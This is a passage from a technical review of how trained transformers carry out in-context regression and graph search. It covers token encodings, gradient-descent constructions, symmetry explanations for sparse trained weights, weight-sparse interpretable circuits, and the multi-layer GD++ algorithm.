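This sensitivity shows which token the first layer uses, but not what the second layer does with it. The evidence that the second layer takes a gradient step is the matching loss, which is weaker evidence than the weight comparison the same researchers made for joined tokens. They also could not train the network with linear attention in both layers, so they used a softmax in the first. The construction works without a softmax, so a linear layer can express an algorithm that training did not find. A softmax may make copying easier to learn because the head only has to give the next token the highest score and can then suppress the others by scaling up its weights, whereas a linear head has to bring all the other scores to zero.

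Alternating input and label tokens is useful in networks with a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, so each input can serve as a query before its label appears. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses this format for two-layer transformers, with inputs and labels in separate coordinates and learned positional codes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the same format and counts the prediction errors at every label. The paper's reason is that many regression algorithms make the same prediction once the context is long, so late predictions alone may not distinguish them. Both papers study full transformers with layer normalisation and multi-layer perceptrons. The later paper's model has 512 embedding dimensions, so an entry of its attention matrices has no obvious meaning in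 terms of inputs and labels.

### A slot for the weight estimate

With joined tokens, the layer changes the labels and never stores its estimate of w. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) uses an encoding that stores the estimate in a token. Each token has four slots, for an input, a label, a weight vector and a constant. The examples are (x_j, y_j, 0, 0), and another token, (0, 0, w, 1), holds the current estimate. The network has to output a better estimate rather than a label.

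Only three blocks are nonzero in the weights for a gradient step. Q has the identity in the block that pairs an example's input with the estimate, and −1 in the entry that pairs its label with the constant. The score of example j is therefore x_j^T w − y_j, the error of the current estimate on that example. P has −η times the identity in the block from the input slot to the weight slot, and the layer divides by n. The head adds

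−(η/n) Σ_j (x_j^T w − y_j) x_j

to the estimate, which is a gradient step. The estimate token contributes nothing to the sum because its input and label slots are zero, so the layer doesn't need a mask.

The algorithm is the same as with joined tokens, but the scores and values have different roles. The table shows both versions on the prompt from the worked example, with η/n = 0.2, a query of 3 and a starting estimate of 0.

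| Example | Joined tokens: score | Added to the query's label slot | Weight slot: score | Added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | −1.2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −4.8 | −4 | 1.6 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | −1.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | −7.2 | | 2.4 |

The estimate 2.4 gives the prediction 2.4 × 3 = 7.2, the same as the joined version's result after its sign change. But the input-to-input block of Q, which holds the identity when the tokens are joined, contains only zeros in the version with a weight slot.

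With the new format, the network can easily take another step by appending its output to the prompt as a new estimate token and running again. This is a form of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results before the answer. Starting from an estimate of 2.4, the next pass gives 1.92, close to the true value of 2. For a single pass with Gaussian data, Huang and colleagues prove that the best layer takes one gradient step with η = n/(n+d+1), as with joined tokens. They also prove that gradient flow can train the layer to carry out many accurate steps in succession.

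Their convergence theorem is weak evidence that a network would discover this pattern by itself. All blocks outside the three start at zero, and the theorem shows they stay there. The −1 in Q stays fixed, and the two remaining blocks start as symmetric matrices with the same eigenvectors. The training targets are also the successive gradient descent estimates, so the network learns to imitate an algorithm the experimenters have already run.

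### Edges of a graph

The same questions about encoding arise outside regression. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study depth-first search on a directed graph. The search moves along an edge to an unvisited node whenever it can and otherwise steps back to the node it came from. The prompt lists each edge as three tokens: its source, its destination and a marker. The model then writes out the nodes it visits.

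For a graph with N nodes, each token has four blocks of N coordinates, plus positional coordinates. A block represents a node as a one-hot vector. The endpoints of edges start in the fourth block, and the visited nodes start in the first. In the construction, the first layer uses softmax attention and positional codes to copy from the preceding token. It copies the source of each edge into the third block of the destination token, and the previously visited node into the second block of each visited node's token.

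After this step, an edge from s to t is a single token (0, 0, s, t), apart from a small error in the copied part. The block of G that connects the fourth slot with the third is the sum of t s^T over all edges, which is the adjacency matrix of the graph. Multiplying this matrix by the current node's vector gives the sum of the vectors of the nodes that the current node points to.

The second layer has two heads with linear attention. One, the forward head, looks up these neighbours and subtracts one for each visit the model has made to a node. If node 1 has edges to nodes 2 and 3, and the model has visited 1, 2 and 1 again, the lookup gives one count each for 2 and 3, and subtracting the visits leaves −2 for node 1, 0 for node 2 and 1 for node 3. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves only node 3. The other head gives a smaller positive score to the node from which the model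 entered the current one, so the model steps back only when the current node has no unvisited neighbour.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that when the two ends of each edge are in separate tokens, a one-layer network on dense graphs needs the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision to grow at least as fast as N². With two layers, the product needs to grow only about as fast as N log N. If the prompt gave each edge and each move as one token, the second layer could do the search by itself.

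Training changed only four N × N blocks of the query-key products in this network, while the copying layer and the value and projection matrices kept their constructed values. Because all nodes are interchangeable in the training data, each block needs only one value on its diagonal and another off it, for a total of eight numbers. In a run with 16 nodes, the full matrices came close to this form, and the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test states. The experiment supports the account of how the heads learn where to attend, but it provides no evidence that training would find the copying step or the block format, since the experimenters supplied both.

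### When the network learns its own coordinates

Hagiwara gave the network more freedom, with learned input weights that map each token to four embedding coordinates, two layers of two linear attention heads each, and learned output weights. The task is regression on a single input with an intercept, and the tokens are (1, x_j, y_j). A head can add only products of three token entries, so it can form a plain sum such as Σ x_j only because one entry is the constant 1. The network needs these sums to compute the means.

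The model also normalises each layer's attention output, so it isn't a linear transformer in the strict sense. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, and this division lets the network compute non-polynomial functions. The least-squares slope is C/V, where V is the variance of the inputs in the prompt and C is their covariance with the labels. In Hagiwara's construction, the first layer subtracts the means from the inputs and labels. The second layer's attention heads then produce the vector (V, s, −s, −V), where s is a very small multiple of C times the centred query. The standard deviation of this vector is almost exactly V/√2, so normalisation turns s into √2 s/V, which is proportional to the slope C/V times the centred query.

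The construction needs many examples because the sum includes the query token, which slightly shifts the means. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) discusses the same difficulty. The attention sum doesn't distinguish the query from the other tokens, so a network needs a mask or positional codes to treat it separately.

To test the construction, Hagiwara trained the model ten times on prompts with 50 examples, using the least-squares prediction as the target. He added an ℓ1 penalty, proportional to the sum of absolute values, on the input and output weights. This penalty depends on the basis. For example, rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees raises its sum of absolute values from 1 to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours embeddings in which each coordinate carries few variables.

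If a trained model divides by V as in the construction, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second normalisation should vary with 1/V from prompt to prompt. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. Hagiwara examined one of these runs in detail; it had a correlation of 0.91 and a mean squared error of 0.00072. The run with the lowest error, 0.00063, had a correlation of only 0.51, and another with an error of 0.00074 had a correlation of 0.10. The same small network can apparently solve the task equally well in several ways.

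In the run he examined, the first embedding coordinate carried mainly the label, the second the constant, the third a mixture of input and label, and the fourth the input. The construction uses a different order, with the constant first, then the input, the label and a mixture. An analyst therefore needs the input weights to know which entries of the attention matrices to compare. The smaller input weights were not exactly zero.

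The output weights were easier to read. The final layer has 204 cells, four for each of 51 tokens, and one cell had a far larger output weight than the rest. This cell is the third coordinate of the query token, which the construction also uses. Its value had a correlation of −0.994 with the least-squares prediction, and the output weight can reverse the sign. When Hagiwara set all the other output weights to zero, the predictions stayed close to the least-squares line.

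This correlation shows where the answer is, but it is little evidence of how the network computed it, because any well-trained network with one dominant output cell would show something similar. The evidence for the method is the correlation of 0.91 with 1/V. The single cell didn't fully reproduce the model's output, and Hagiwara concludes that some other mechanism improves the fit, perhaps through the third coordinate of the other tokens. He reports similar results without the penalty and leaves a detailed comparison with gradient descent to future work.

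### Does a convenient encoding give the answer away?

One objection to the results with joined tokens is that the experimenter builds part of the algorithm into the encoding. The prompt pairs each input with its label, so G contains S_xy before training begins, and a single layer can use few other sums.

The most direct evidence that a network can join tokens itself is the alternating-token experiment of von Oswald and colleagues, in which the model's first layer learned to use the neighbouring token. Models trained on next-step prediction also join neighbouring tokens internally, as described below. Because the network produces the joined format in these cases, it is reasonable to study the later layers as if they had received joined tokens from the start.

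The objection is still partly right. With joined tokens, the network needs one less layer and doesn't have to learn a difficult step, so these results can't show that a network would learn the whole procedure from raw data. The alternating-token experiment also succeeded only with a softmax in the first layer.

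## Why are the trained weights sparse, and what do the zeros show?

The sparsity pattern of a weight matrix is the set of positions where its entries are zero or nearly zero. With 10-dimensional inputs and joined tokens, P and Q together have 242 entries. In the one-layer model that von Oswald and colleagues trained, all but 11 of these were close to zero. A zero may be part of the learned algorithm, but it can also be left over from the start of training, or come from a penalty on large weights or a restriction that the experimenter imposed. It is evidence about the learned algorithm only if training could have changed the entry and did not.

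### Entries that the loss ignores

As explained earlier, the prediction of a one-layer model does not depend on the last column of Q or on any row of P except the last. The loss therefore has exactly zero gradient with respect to these 121 of the 242 entries, and gradient descent leaves them at their starting values. If those values are tiny, they appear as zeros in a heat map. So of the 231 zeros in the example above, 121 were certain before training began, and 110 resulted from training.

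Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, has a similar effect. The one-layer model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* has a single trained matrix with (D+1)² entries for D-dimensional inputs, but its prediction doesn't use the last column. The training loss includes a penalty on squared weights, which pushes that column to zero whatever its initial values. A simple way to find unused entries in any trained model is to replace entries with large numbers and check whether the predictions change.

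In a deeper network, only the last layer has ignored entries of this kind. When Ahn and colleagues trained three layers, they left out the last layer's input-to-input block of P because it does not affect the loss.

### What symmetry explains

The optimality proof for one layer used two symmetries of the task, rotations of the inputs and joint sign flips of w and the labels. They also constrain the weights themselves, at any depth. Both changes multiply every token by a matrix T, which is [R 0; 0 1] for a rotation R and [I 0; 0 −1] for the sign flip. Since T^T T = I,

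P (T G T^T) Q T e_i = T (T^T P T) G (T^T Q T) e_i.

A network with weights P and Q therefore processes the changed prompt the same way a network with weights T^T P T and T^T Q T processes the original one, so the two networks have the same average loss.

If no rotation, reflection or sign flip changes P and Q, they must have the form

P = [p_x I 0; 0 p_y], Q = [q_x I 0; 0 q_y].

The blocks between inputs and labels are vectors, and only the zero vector stays the same under every rotation. The input blocks stay the same only if they are multiples of the identity. This leaves four free parameters instead of 242. Vladymyrov and colleagues build this form into the diagonal models they use for tasks with unknown noise.

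At such a symmetric point, the gradient is symmetric too, so it is zero wherever the pattern has a zero. Gradient descent that starts at a symmetric point therefore keeps those entries at zero. The symmetric point with the lowest loss is also a critical point of the full loss.

A critical point need not be a minimum. For example, the function (a² − 1)² doesn't change when a changes sign, and its only symmetric point, a = 0, is a critical point but a local maximum. The minima are at 1 and −1. If a loss is convex, averaging a minimum with all its transformed copies gives a symmetric point with no higher loss. The loss of a linear transformer is not convex in P and Q, so this argument fails for them. With one layer, we can apply it to the coefficients of the layer's polynomial, because the prediction is linear in them and the squared error is therefore convex. This doesn't work for deeper networks,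 whose predictions are not linear in the coefficients of each layer.

Ahn and colleagues prove a weaker result for any number of layers. They assume inputs with covariance Σ and weight vectors with covariance Σ^-1. They set all of Q to zero except the input block, −A, and all of P to zero except a 1 in the corner. They prove that the gradient can be made arbitrarily small by choosing weights where every layer's A is a multiple of Σ^-1. The proof uses the symmetry of the prompts to construct a path through these weights along which the loss falls as fast as under gradient flow. They also prove that the loss can have several critical points, so training could end at other weights.

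One experiment suggests that the trained matrices A need not be sparse when the input covariance Σ is not a multiple of the identity. The experimenters trained a three-layer linear transformer on prompts with 20 examples and five input dimensions, starting from random matrices A. The input variances were unequal, and their principal directions were chosen at random in each of five runs. The loss came close to zero, and Σ^1/2 A Σ^1/2 approached a multiple of the identity in every layer, as it should if A is a multiple of Σ^-1. The matrices A themselves had few zeros, but they were almost diagonal in the basis of Σ's principal directions, which someone who didn't know Σ could miss. The experimenters fixed the zeros outside A, so the experiment provides no evidence that training would have found them.

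### When heads have low rank

A small change to the architecture can make the best weights less symmetric than the task. Suppose the inputs are isotropic and a head's key and query matrices have one row each, so Q has rank one. The head's input block then cannot be a multiple of the identity. By the earlier formula for the loss of one layer, the best the head can do is take a gradient step along a single direction, with the preconditioner η a a^T for a unit vector a. Every direction gives the same loss. In two dimensions, the preconditioner is η [1 0; 0 0] if a lies along the first axis, and η [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] if it lies at 45 degrees. The first matrix has three zeros and the second has none, but only the random starting weights determine which one training produces. With two heads, the preconditioners can add up to η times the identity even if neither contains a zero.

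Zhang, Singh and colleagues studied heads of this kind when they compared separate and merged keys and queries, as described earlier. The separate version has 2^D fixed points, one for each subset of the D principal directions that the heads may have learned, and learning each direction reduces to a differential equation in one variable. The merged version has two fixed points, one where the model always predicts zero and one where it has learned every direction. Low rank on a plateau is therefore a stage of training rather than a property of the finished algorithm.

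Small initial weights can produce low rank even in large matrices. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) considers an early phase of transformer training in which the keys and queries are still small and the other weights hardly change. The keys and queries then grow in proportion to each other, so the direction with the highest growth rate soon dominates. If two directions start equal and grow at rates of 1 and 0.5, the first is about 150 times larger after 10 units of time. The paper proves that the normalised key and query matrices collapse in rank. Low rank is easier to interpret than a zero in that it doesn't depend on the basis, but it can still come from the training process rather than the task.

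The optimiser also affects how the heads learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies the equations of Zhang, Singh and colleagues to an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser that equalises the singular values of each weight update. With this optimiser, all heads learn at the same time instead of one after another.

The starting weights can determine the whole pattern of zeros. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the key and query matrices start as small multiples of the identity. Gradient flow keeps their principal directions fixed and changes only the scale along each. Both matrices stay diagonal in the basis of those directions throughout training, so their zeros are not evidence of anything learned in training.

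A clean diagonal also requires enough training data, even if the task has all the symmetry needed. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) trains merged and separate key and query matrices on a fixed set of prompts. With plenty of prompts, both versions reach a similar diagonal structure, which is the optimal solution. With fewer than D² prompts, the separate version generalises better.

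### Alternating zeros in a time series

Regression on independent examples has an unusual amount of symmetry. Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026), in *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, study a task with much less. Each prompt comes from a new linear dynamical system, whose hidden state h_t has five coordinates and changes according to

h_(t+1) = F h_t + noise, y_t = c^T h_t + noise.

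The network receives only y_1 to y_29 and has to predict y_30. If F, c and the noise levels were known, the Kalman filter, a standard recursive estimator, would give the best prediction. Without them, a practical approach is linear regression of each observation on the s observations before it, where s is the window size. The error from ignoring older observations shrinks exponentially as the window grows.

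Each token holds a window and the observation that follows it. For the series 3, 5, 4, 6 and a window of 2, the tokens are (3, 5, 4), (5, 4, 6) and the query (4, 6, 0). The slots now hold observations from successive times, so rotating the inputs would mix them and change the task. The argument for scalar blocks therefore no longer applies.

One symmetry remains because the experimenters draw F with F and −F equally likely. Replacing F by −F has the same effect on the distribution as flipping the sign of every other observation, so products such as y_1 y_2 average to zero, while products such as y_1 y_3 don't. With a one-dimensional state and no noise, for instance, y_1 y_2 = c² F³ h_0² changes sign with F, but y_1 y_3 = c² F⁴ h_0² does not. Products of four or six observations also average to zero if their time indices sum to an odd number.

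These averages determine the gradient of the loss. Vladarean and colleagues show that the averages put alternating zeros into the condition for a critical point, and that weights with a matching pattern reproduce these zeros. In this pattern, an entry in the last row of P or the first s columns of Q can be nonzero only if it connects slots an even number of time steps apart. They do not prove that the best weights have this pattern. The symmetry would also permit the opposite pattern, where an entry can be nonzero only if it connects slots an odd number of steps apart, because the sign changes in P and Q cancel.

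In the trained model with a window of 2, the last row of P was (1.31, −0.01, −1.94), and

Q = [1.91 0.02 0.00; −0.01 −0.78 0.00; −2.35 0.00 0.00].

The last column of Q is one that the loss ignores. Among the nine entries that affect the prediction, the four that should be zero are at most 0.02 in size, and the other five are at least 0.78. The same pattern appeared with other window sizes:

| Window | Last row of P after training | Entries that affect the prediction | Allowed to be nonzero |
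|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.00, −1.34) | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | (1.31, −0.01, −1.94) | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | (0.00, 1.46, 0.01, −2.28) | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | (−1.84, 0.00, 1.44, 0.00, 0.89) | 25 | 13 |

The initial weights in these runs were about a millionth in size, and the optimiser used weight decay. At the listed learning rates, decay alone would have shrunk an ignored entry by about half at most, so the zeros in the ignored positions are left over from the small initial weights.

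The other zeros are better evidence, although starting from small weights also helped keep these entries near zero. Weights close to zero are close to a symmetric point, where the gradient hardly affects the entries that the pattern sets to zero. Random variation between batches would still have pushed these entries away from zero if that reduced the loss, but they stayed small for 8,000 training steps. Starting from large random weights would be a stricter test.

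Vladarean and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other families of systems. The pattern was least clear when F was not symmetric and the window was 3. Two entries of Q that should have been zero were −0.03, while the entries that the pattern allows were only between −0.07 and −0.12. To track the pattern during training, they counted every entry below 0.1 in absolute value as zero. This threshold works for the table above, but in the nonsymmetric case it would have removed most of the entries that the pattern allows.

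For a window of 1, the pattern leaves one number in each matrix, in the corner of P and the corner of Q. Vladarean and colleagues prove that the best layer has this form and takes one gradient step from zero on the loss for predicting y_(t+1) from y_t. With S = Σ_t y_t y_(t+1) and n examples, the step size is

η = n E[y_29 y_30 S] / E[y_29² S²],

where E denotes the average over prompts. This is the regression slope that gave the best learning rate in the ICLR Blogposts replication, so the dependence between successive examples changes the step size but not the algorithm. The trained corners were −1.34 and −1.36. Their signs are arbitrary, and their product gives a step size of 1.82.

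### Why the pattern doesn't settle the algorithm

With larger windows, the trained layer no longer takes a plain gradient step. To see what it computes, treat each window as an input x_j and the next observation as its label y_j. Let H = S_xx/n, g = S_xy/n, and let γ be the average squared label. H measures the curvature of the regression loss, and g is the negative gradient at zero. Write the last row of P as (a^T, b), and let M and r be the transposes of Q_xx and Q_yx. Multiplying out P G Q shows that the layer predicts u^T x_q, with

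u = M H a + b M g + (a^T g + b γ) r.

If a and r were zero, u would be b M g, a gradient step with a preconditioner. Those weights also fit the alternating pattern, so the zeros cannot rule this algorithm out. The nonzero entries rule it out, because with a window of 2, the first entry of a is 1.31 and the first entry of r is −2.35. The pattern removes about half of the possible weights, but for a window of 4 it still leaves 13 free numbers, and different values give different algorithms.

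Vladarean and colleagues interpret the trained layer as a relative of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method. Conjugate gradient minimises a quadratic loss by choosing each new direction so that moving along it doesn't undo the progress made in earlier ones. Starting from zero, two steps with M as the preconditioner give

u = τ1 M H M g + τ2 M g,

where the method computes τ1 and τ2 from the data in the prompt. The term M g appears in both formulas. But a single layer cannot compute M H M g, because H and g are both sums over the prompt and the layer uses G only once. Where the method has M g, the layer has the vector a, which is fixed in its weights.

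The interpretation is therefore plausible only if M H a and M H M g point in similar directions. Vladarean and colleagues tested this for a window of 4. They replaced H and g with their averages over batches of 16,000 sequences and computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The cosine was 0.88 ± 0.05 over five random seeds for systems with diagonal F and 0.93 ± 0.01 for systems with randomly rotated F.

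The vector r has no counterpart in the standard method. Some variants, called augmented Krylov methods, add extra directions to correct errors that the usual steps reduce too slowly. Vladarean and colleagues found a cosine of −0.99 between M H r and the preconditioned error that remains at a, in both families of systems. They take this as a sign that r acts as such a correction, but call the results preliminary.

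These cosines are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Averaging over sequences removes all products of observations an odd number of steps apart, so each of the compared vectors has nonzero entries only in the first and third slots. They are also all products with M. For systems with diagonal F, the part of M that acts on these two slots is

[−0.68 0.66; −1.58 1.41].

M has a condition number of about 60, so it maps most vectors close to a single line, and even unrelated vectors would often have a cosine near 1 or −1 afterward. The averages also don't show what happens on individual prompts, where g varies and a stays the same. The trained weights show that the layer computes more than a gradient step, but the connection to conjugate gradient remains a hypothesis.

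### Zeros imposed on language models

Researchers can also deliberately create zeros after training. Pruning removes weights, and rounding weights to a few values to help extract an explicit algorithm can set small ones to zero. Such a zero shows that the model can work without the weight, but doesn't show that training left it unused.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) impose the zeros during training instead. After each update, they keep only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models are full transformers with softmax attention and multi-layer perceptrons, trained on Python code.

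These zeros make individual weights more meaningful, although they carry no information about symmetries of the data. The limit on nonzero weights rules out most of the arbitrary mixing of keys and queries described earlier, so the model has to compute in coordinates where each part has few connections.

To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that still performs well when they fix everything else at its average activation. Among models with equal overall training loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

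One circuit with only nine connections closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed. A correct prediction about new inputs supports a circuit better than the circuit's small size does, although it tests only one property of the mechanism.

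The circuits cover only chosen tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether single nonzero weights have a recognisable role across all the text a model processes. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python rules to describe these places.

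To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of all positions.

They compared Gao and colleagues' sparse model with a sparse and a dense model by Drori (2026) and with Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights whose rule passed on new text. The stricter criterion in the last column uses ten separate text samples and requires the average score to be reliably high.

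| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the share in sparse models as 12 to 31%, which matches neither column. The ranking of the models is more reliable than any single percentage, because it stayed the same whichever of four language models wrote the rules, while the percentages changed by up to about 30 points.

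A valid rule also explains less than an entry of P or Q does in a linear transformer. It describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. Most of the rules only check for certain tokens, so they can miss roles that depend on a wider context. For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98 (1 is perfect), while one that could also use the eight preceding tokens scored 0.83.

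Gao and colleagues report that imposing sparsity also made their models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability. They have not managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and in more complex tasks many neurons still serve several purposes. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable language models this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. In two examples, changing a chosen activation in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model shifted the dense model's predictions in the expected direction, though the shift was weaker in one.

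## What do several trained layers compute together?

One trained layer takes one gradient step, but Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several layers reach a lower loss than gradient descent with one step per layer. This was true of a five-layer model compared with five steps, and of a model that applies a single layer twice compared with two steps, even though they tuned the learning rates of gradient descent. Early in training, the models' predictions closely resembled those of gradient descent, but the resemblance weakened as training went on.

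Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that when a mask keeps the query token out of G, a linear transformer of any depth predicts w^T x_q for some vector w that depends on the examples. Extra layers can therefore only improve the estimate of w, and can't make the prediction nonlinear in x_q. Trained layers improve the estimate faster than gradient descent does.

### Each layer also transforms the inputs

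The GD++ weights differ from those for one gradient step in a single block. With h = η/n, they are

Q = [I 0; 0 0], P = [−c I 0; 0 −h].

The input-to-input block of P, which was zero before, is now −c times the identity. Multiplying out P G Q e_j gives two updates for every token, including the query:

x_j ← (I − c S_xx) x_j and y_j ← y_j − h S_xy^T x_j.

Each layer computes S_xx and S_xy from the inputs and labels it receives. The update that uses S_xy is the usual gradient step, and the update that uses S_xx changes the problem passed to the next layer.

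To see how, take noiseless labels and an eigenvector of S_xx with eigenvalue λ. The eigenvectors stay the same from layer to layer, so we can follow each direction separately. The gradient step multiplies the remaining error along this direction by 1 − hλ. The input update multiplies the inputs by 1 − cλ, and since S_xx contains each input twice, its eigenvalue changes to

λ (1 − cλ)².

After several layers, the remaining error is the product of the factors 1 − hλ, with a new λ and possibly a new h in each layer. Plain gradient descent is the case c = 0, where λ never changes. It is slow when the condition number is large, because a step size small enough for the largest eigenvalue barely reduces the error along the direction of the smallest one.

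Suppose the eigenvalues lie between 0.1 and 1, and set c = 1/(3 × 1) = 1/3, where the 1 in parentheses is the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue becomes 1 × (2/3)² = 0.444, while the smallest only falls to 0.093, so the condition number drops from 10 to about 4.8. The next layer uses c = 1/(3 × 0.444) = 0.75, which gives eigenvalues of 0.198 and 0.081 and a condition number of about 2.4.

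The table continues this example. In each layer, h is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which minimises the worst-case error of that step.

| Layer or step | Condition number before the GD++ layer | Error left by GD++ | Error left by gradient descent | Error left by Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 53% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 22% | 55% | 45% |
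| 4 | 1.46 | 4.2% | 45% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.18% | 37% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 1.005 | 0.0005% | 30% | 0.16% |

Newton's method would multiply the gradient by the inverse of S_xx and solve least squares in one step, but a linear transformer can't invert a matrix. The last column shows an iteration, also named after Newton, that approximates the inverse with matrix products alone. Each step replaces the approximate inverse Z with Z(2I − S_xx Z), which squares the error. The column starts from Z = hI, which gives the same prediction as one gradient step.

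### How many layers GD++ needs

Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that GD++ can reach the least-squares prediction within a relative error ε in a number of layers of the order

log κ + log log(1/ε),

where κ is the condition number of S_xx. Gradient descent with a fixed step size needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps.

The two terms correspond to two phases. While the condition number is large, each layer divides it by almost 9/4, as in the first rows of the table. Ten layers reduce a condition number of 1,000 to about 1.05. In the second phase, the condition number approaches 1 much faster. The function λ(1 − cλ)² peaks at the largest eigenvalue, λ = 1/(3c), and is almost flat nearby, so a layer makes eigenvalues slightly below the largest almost equal to it. A condition number of 1 + δ becomes about 1 + ¾δ². The number of correct digits therefore roughly doubles with each layer, which produces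 the double-logarithm term.

This rate is typical of second-order methods such as Newton's, so Vladymyrov and colleagues classify GD++ as second-order. They offer the theorem as a plausible explanation for an earlier observation that transformers perform much like Newton's method on linear data, although researchers dispute what softmax models compute.

Polynomial degree also explains the advantage of GD++ over gradient descent. After L gradient steps, the error along each direction is a polynomial of degree L in the original eigenvalue. In GD++, every layer replaces each eigenvalue with a cubic polynomial in that eigenvalue, so the error has degree (3^L − 1)/2 after L layers. With five layers, the degree is 121, compared with 5 for gradient descent.

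The theorem shows that suitable values of c and h exist, and its proof doesn't involve training. In the proof, all layers except the last only transform the inputs, and the last takes a single gradient step. Suitable values depend on the range of eigenvalues, but a trained network uses the same values for every prompt. Tripling all the inputs in the example would make the largest eigenvalue 9, and the first layer with c = 1/3 would raise it to 9 × (1 − 3)² = 36. An algorithm that computed c from the current prompt would not have this problem.

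### Do trained models run GD++?

Von Oswald and colleagues tested this most directly in the model that applies one layer twice. GD++ with one tuned h and one tuned c matched the model's loss, predictions, and response to inputs from a wider range. Averaging the trained weights with the GD++ weights also worked, after the same scale correction as for a single layer.

For the five-layer model, the researchers had to tune a separate h and c in every layer, ten numbers in total. The predictions again agreed almost perfectly. But averaging the weights raised the loss for most random seeds, which the researchers attribute to scale factors that interact across layers, so the evidence for five separate layers comes mainly from predictions. The agreement was also weaker on inputs far outside the training range. In models with more than two layers, the researchers clipped all token values to between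 −10 and 10, which limits how far the losses of any two models can diverge on such inputs.

With 25 examples per prompt, the trained c was 0.099, more than twice the 0.043 given by the rule in the convergence proof. The eigenvalues of S_xx across 10,000 tasks ranged from 0.097 to 7.7. By the formula for λ, the trained c reduces the ratio between the ends of this range from about 80 to 16, while the proof's value would reduce it only to 36. Larger values of c are risky because the layer shrinks the largest eigenvalue almost to zero as c approaches 1/7.7 = 0.13. Von Oswald and colleagues saw condition numbers rise sharply once c exceeded 0.1. The eigenvalues are larger with more examples, and the trained c fell accordingly, to 0.056 for 50 examples and 0.029 for 100.

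Vladymyrov and colleagues trained models of different depths, one group with weights restricted to the GD++ form and another with full matrices, on prompts with 20 examples and 10 input dimensions. The table shows the loss at each depth for noiseless labels, taken from the best of five training runs. The last column gives an estimate of the lowest loss that the same number of plain gradient steps could reach with the best fixed learning rate for each step. This estimate is for the limit where the numbers of examples and dimensions grow large while their ratio stays the same.

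| Layers | GD++ form | Full matrices | Plain gradient steps, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-7 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 3 × 10^-12 | 3 × 10^-12 | 0.02 |

(The published losses appear to be half the mean squared error, since the formula for one optimal layer gives 3.55, twice the value in the first row. The estimates are on the same scale.)

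With two or more layers, both groups reach a far lower loss than plain gradient descent could achieve. With two or three layers, the full matrices also beat GD++ by roughly a quarter to a third, so they must use terms that GD++ sets to zero. With four or more layers, this advantage disappears, so those terms no longer improve the loss on noiseless regression. Equal losses don't prove that the full models run GD++, however.

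### Critical points of deep models

Ahn and colleagues studied whether such algorithms minimize the loss. Their two-layer result leaves out the input transformation, so each layer can only take a gradient step with a symmetric preconditioner. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, they prove that the loss has a global minimum where both preconditioners are diagonal, so the model takes two gradient steps with a fixed step size for each coordinate. The theorem does not establish that the step sizes are equal across coordinates, even though the data distribution is symmetric across them.

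Their result on arbitrarily small gradients in deep models, described earlier, also extends to models that transform the inputs. Layer l then has an input block B_l in P as well as an input block A_l in Q. For the same data as before, the gradient can be made arbitrarily small with weights of the form

A_l = a_l Σ^-1 and B_l = b_l I,

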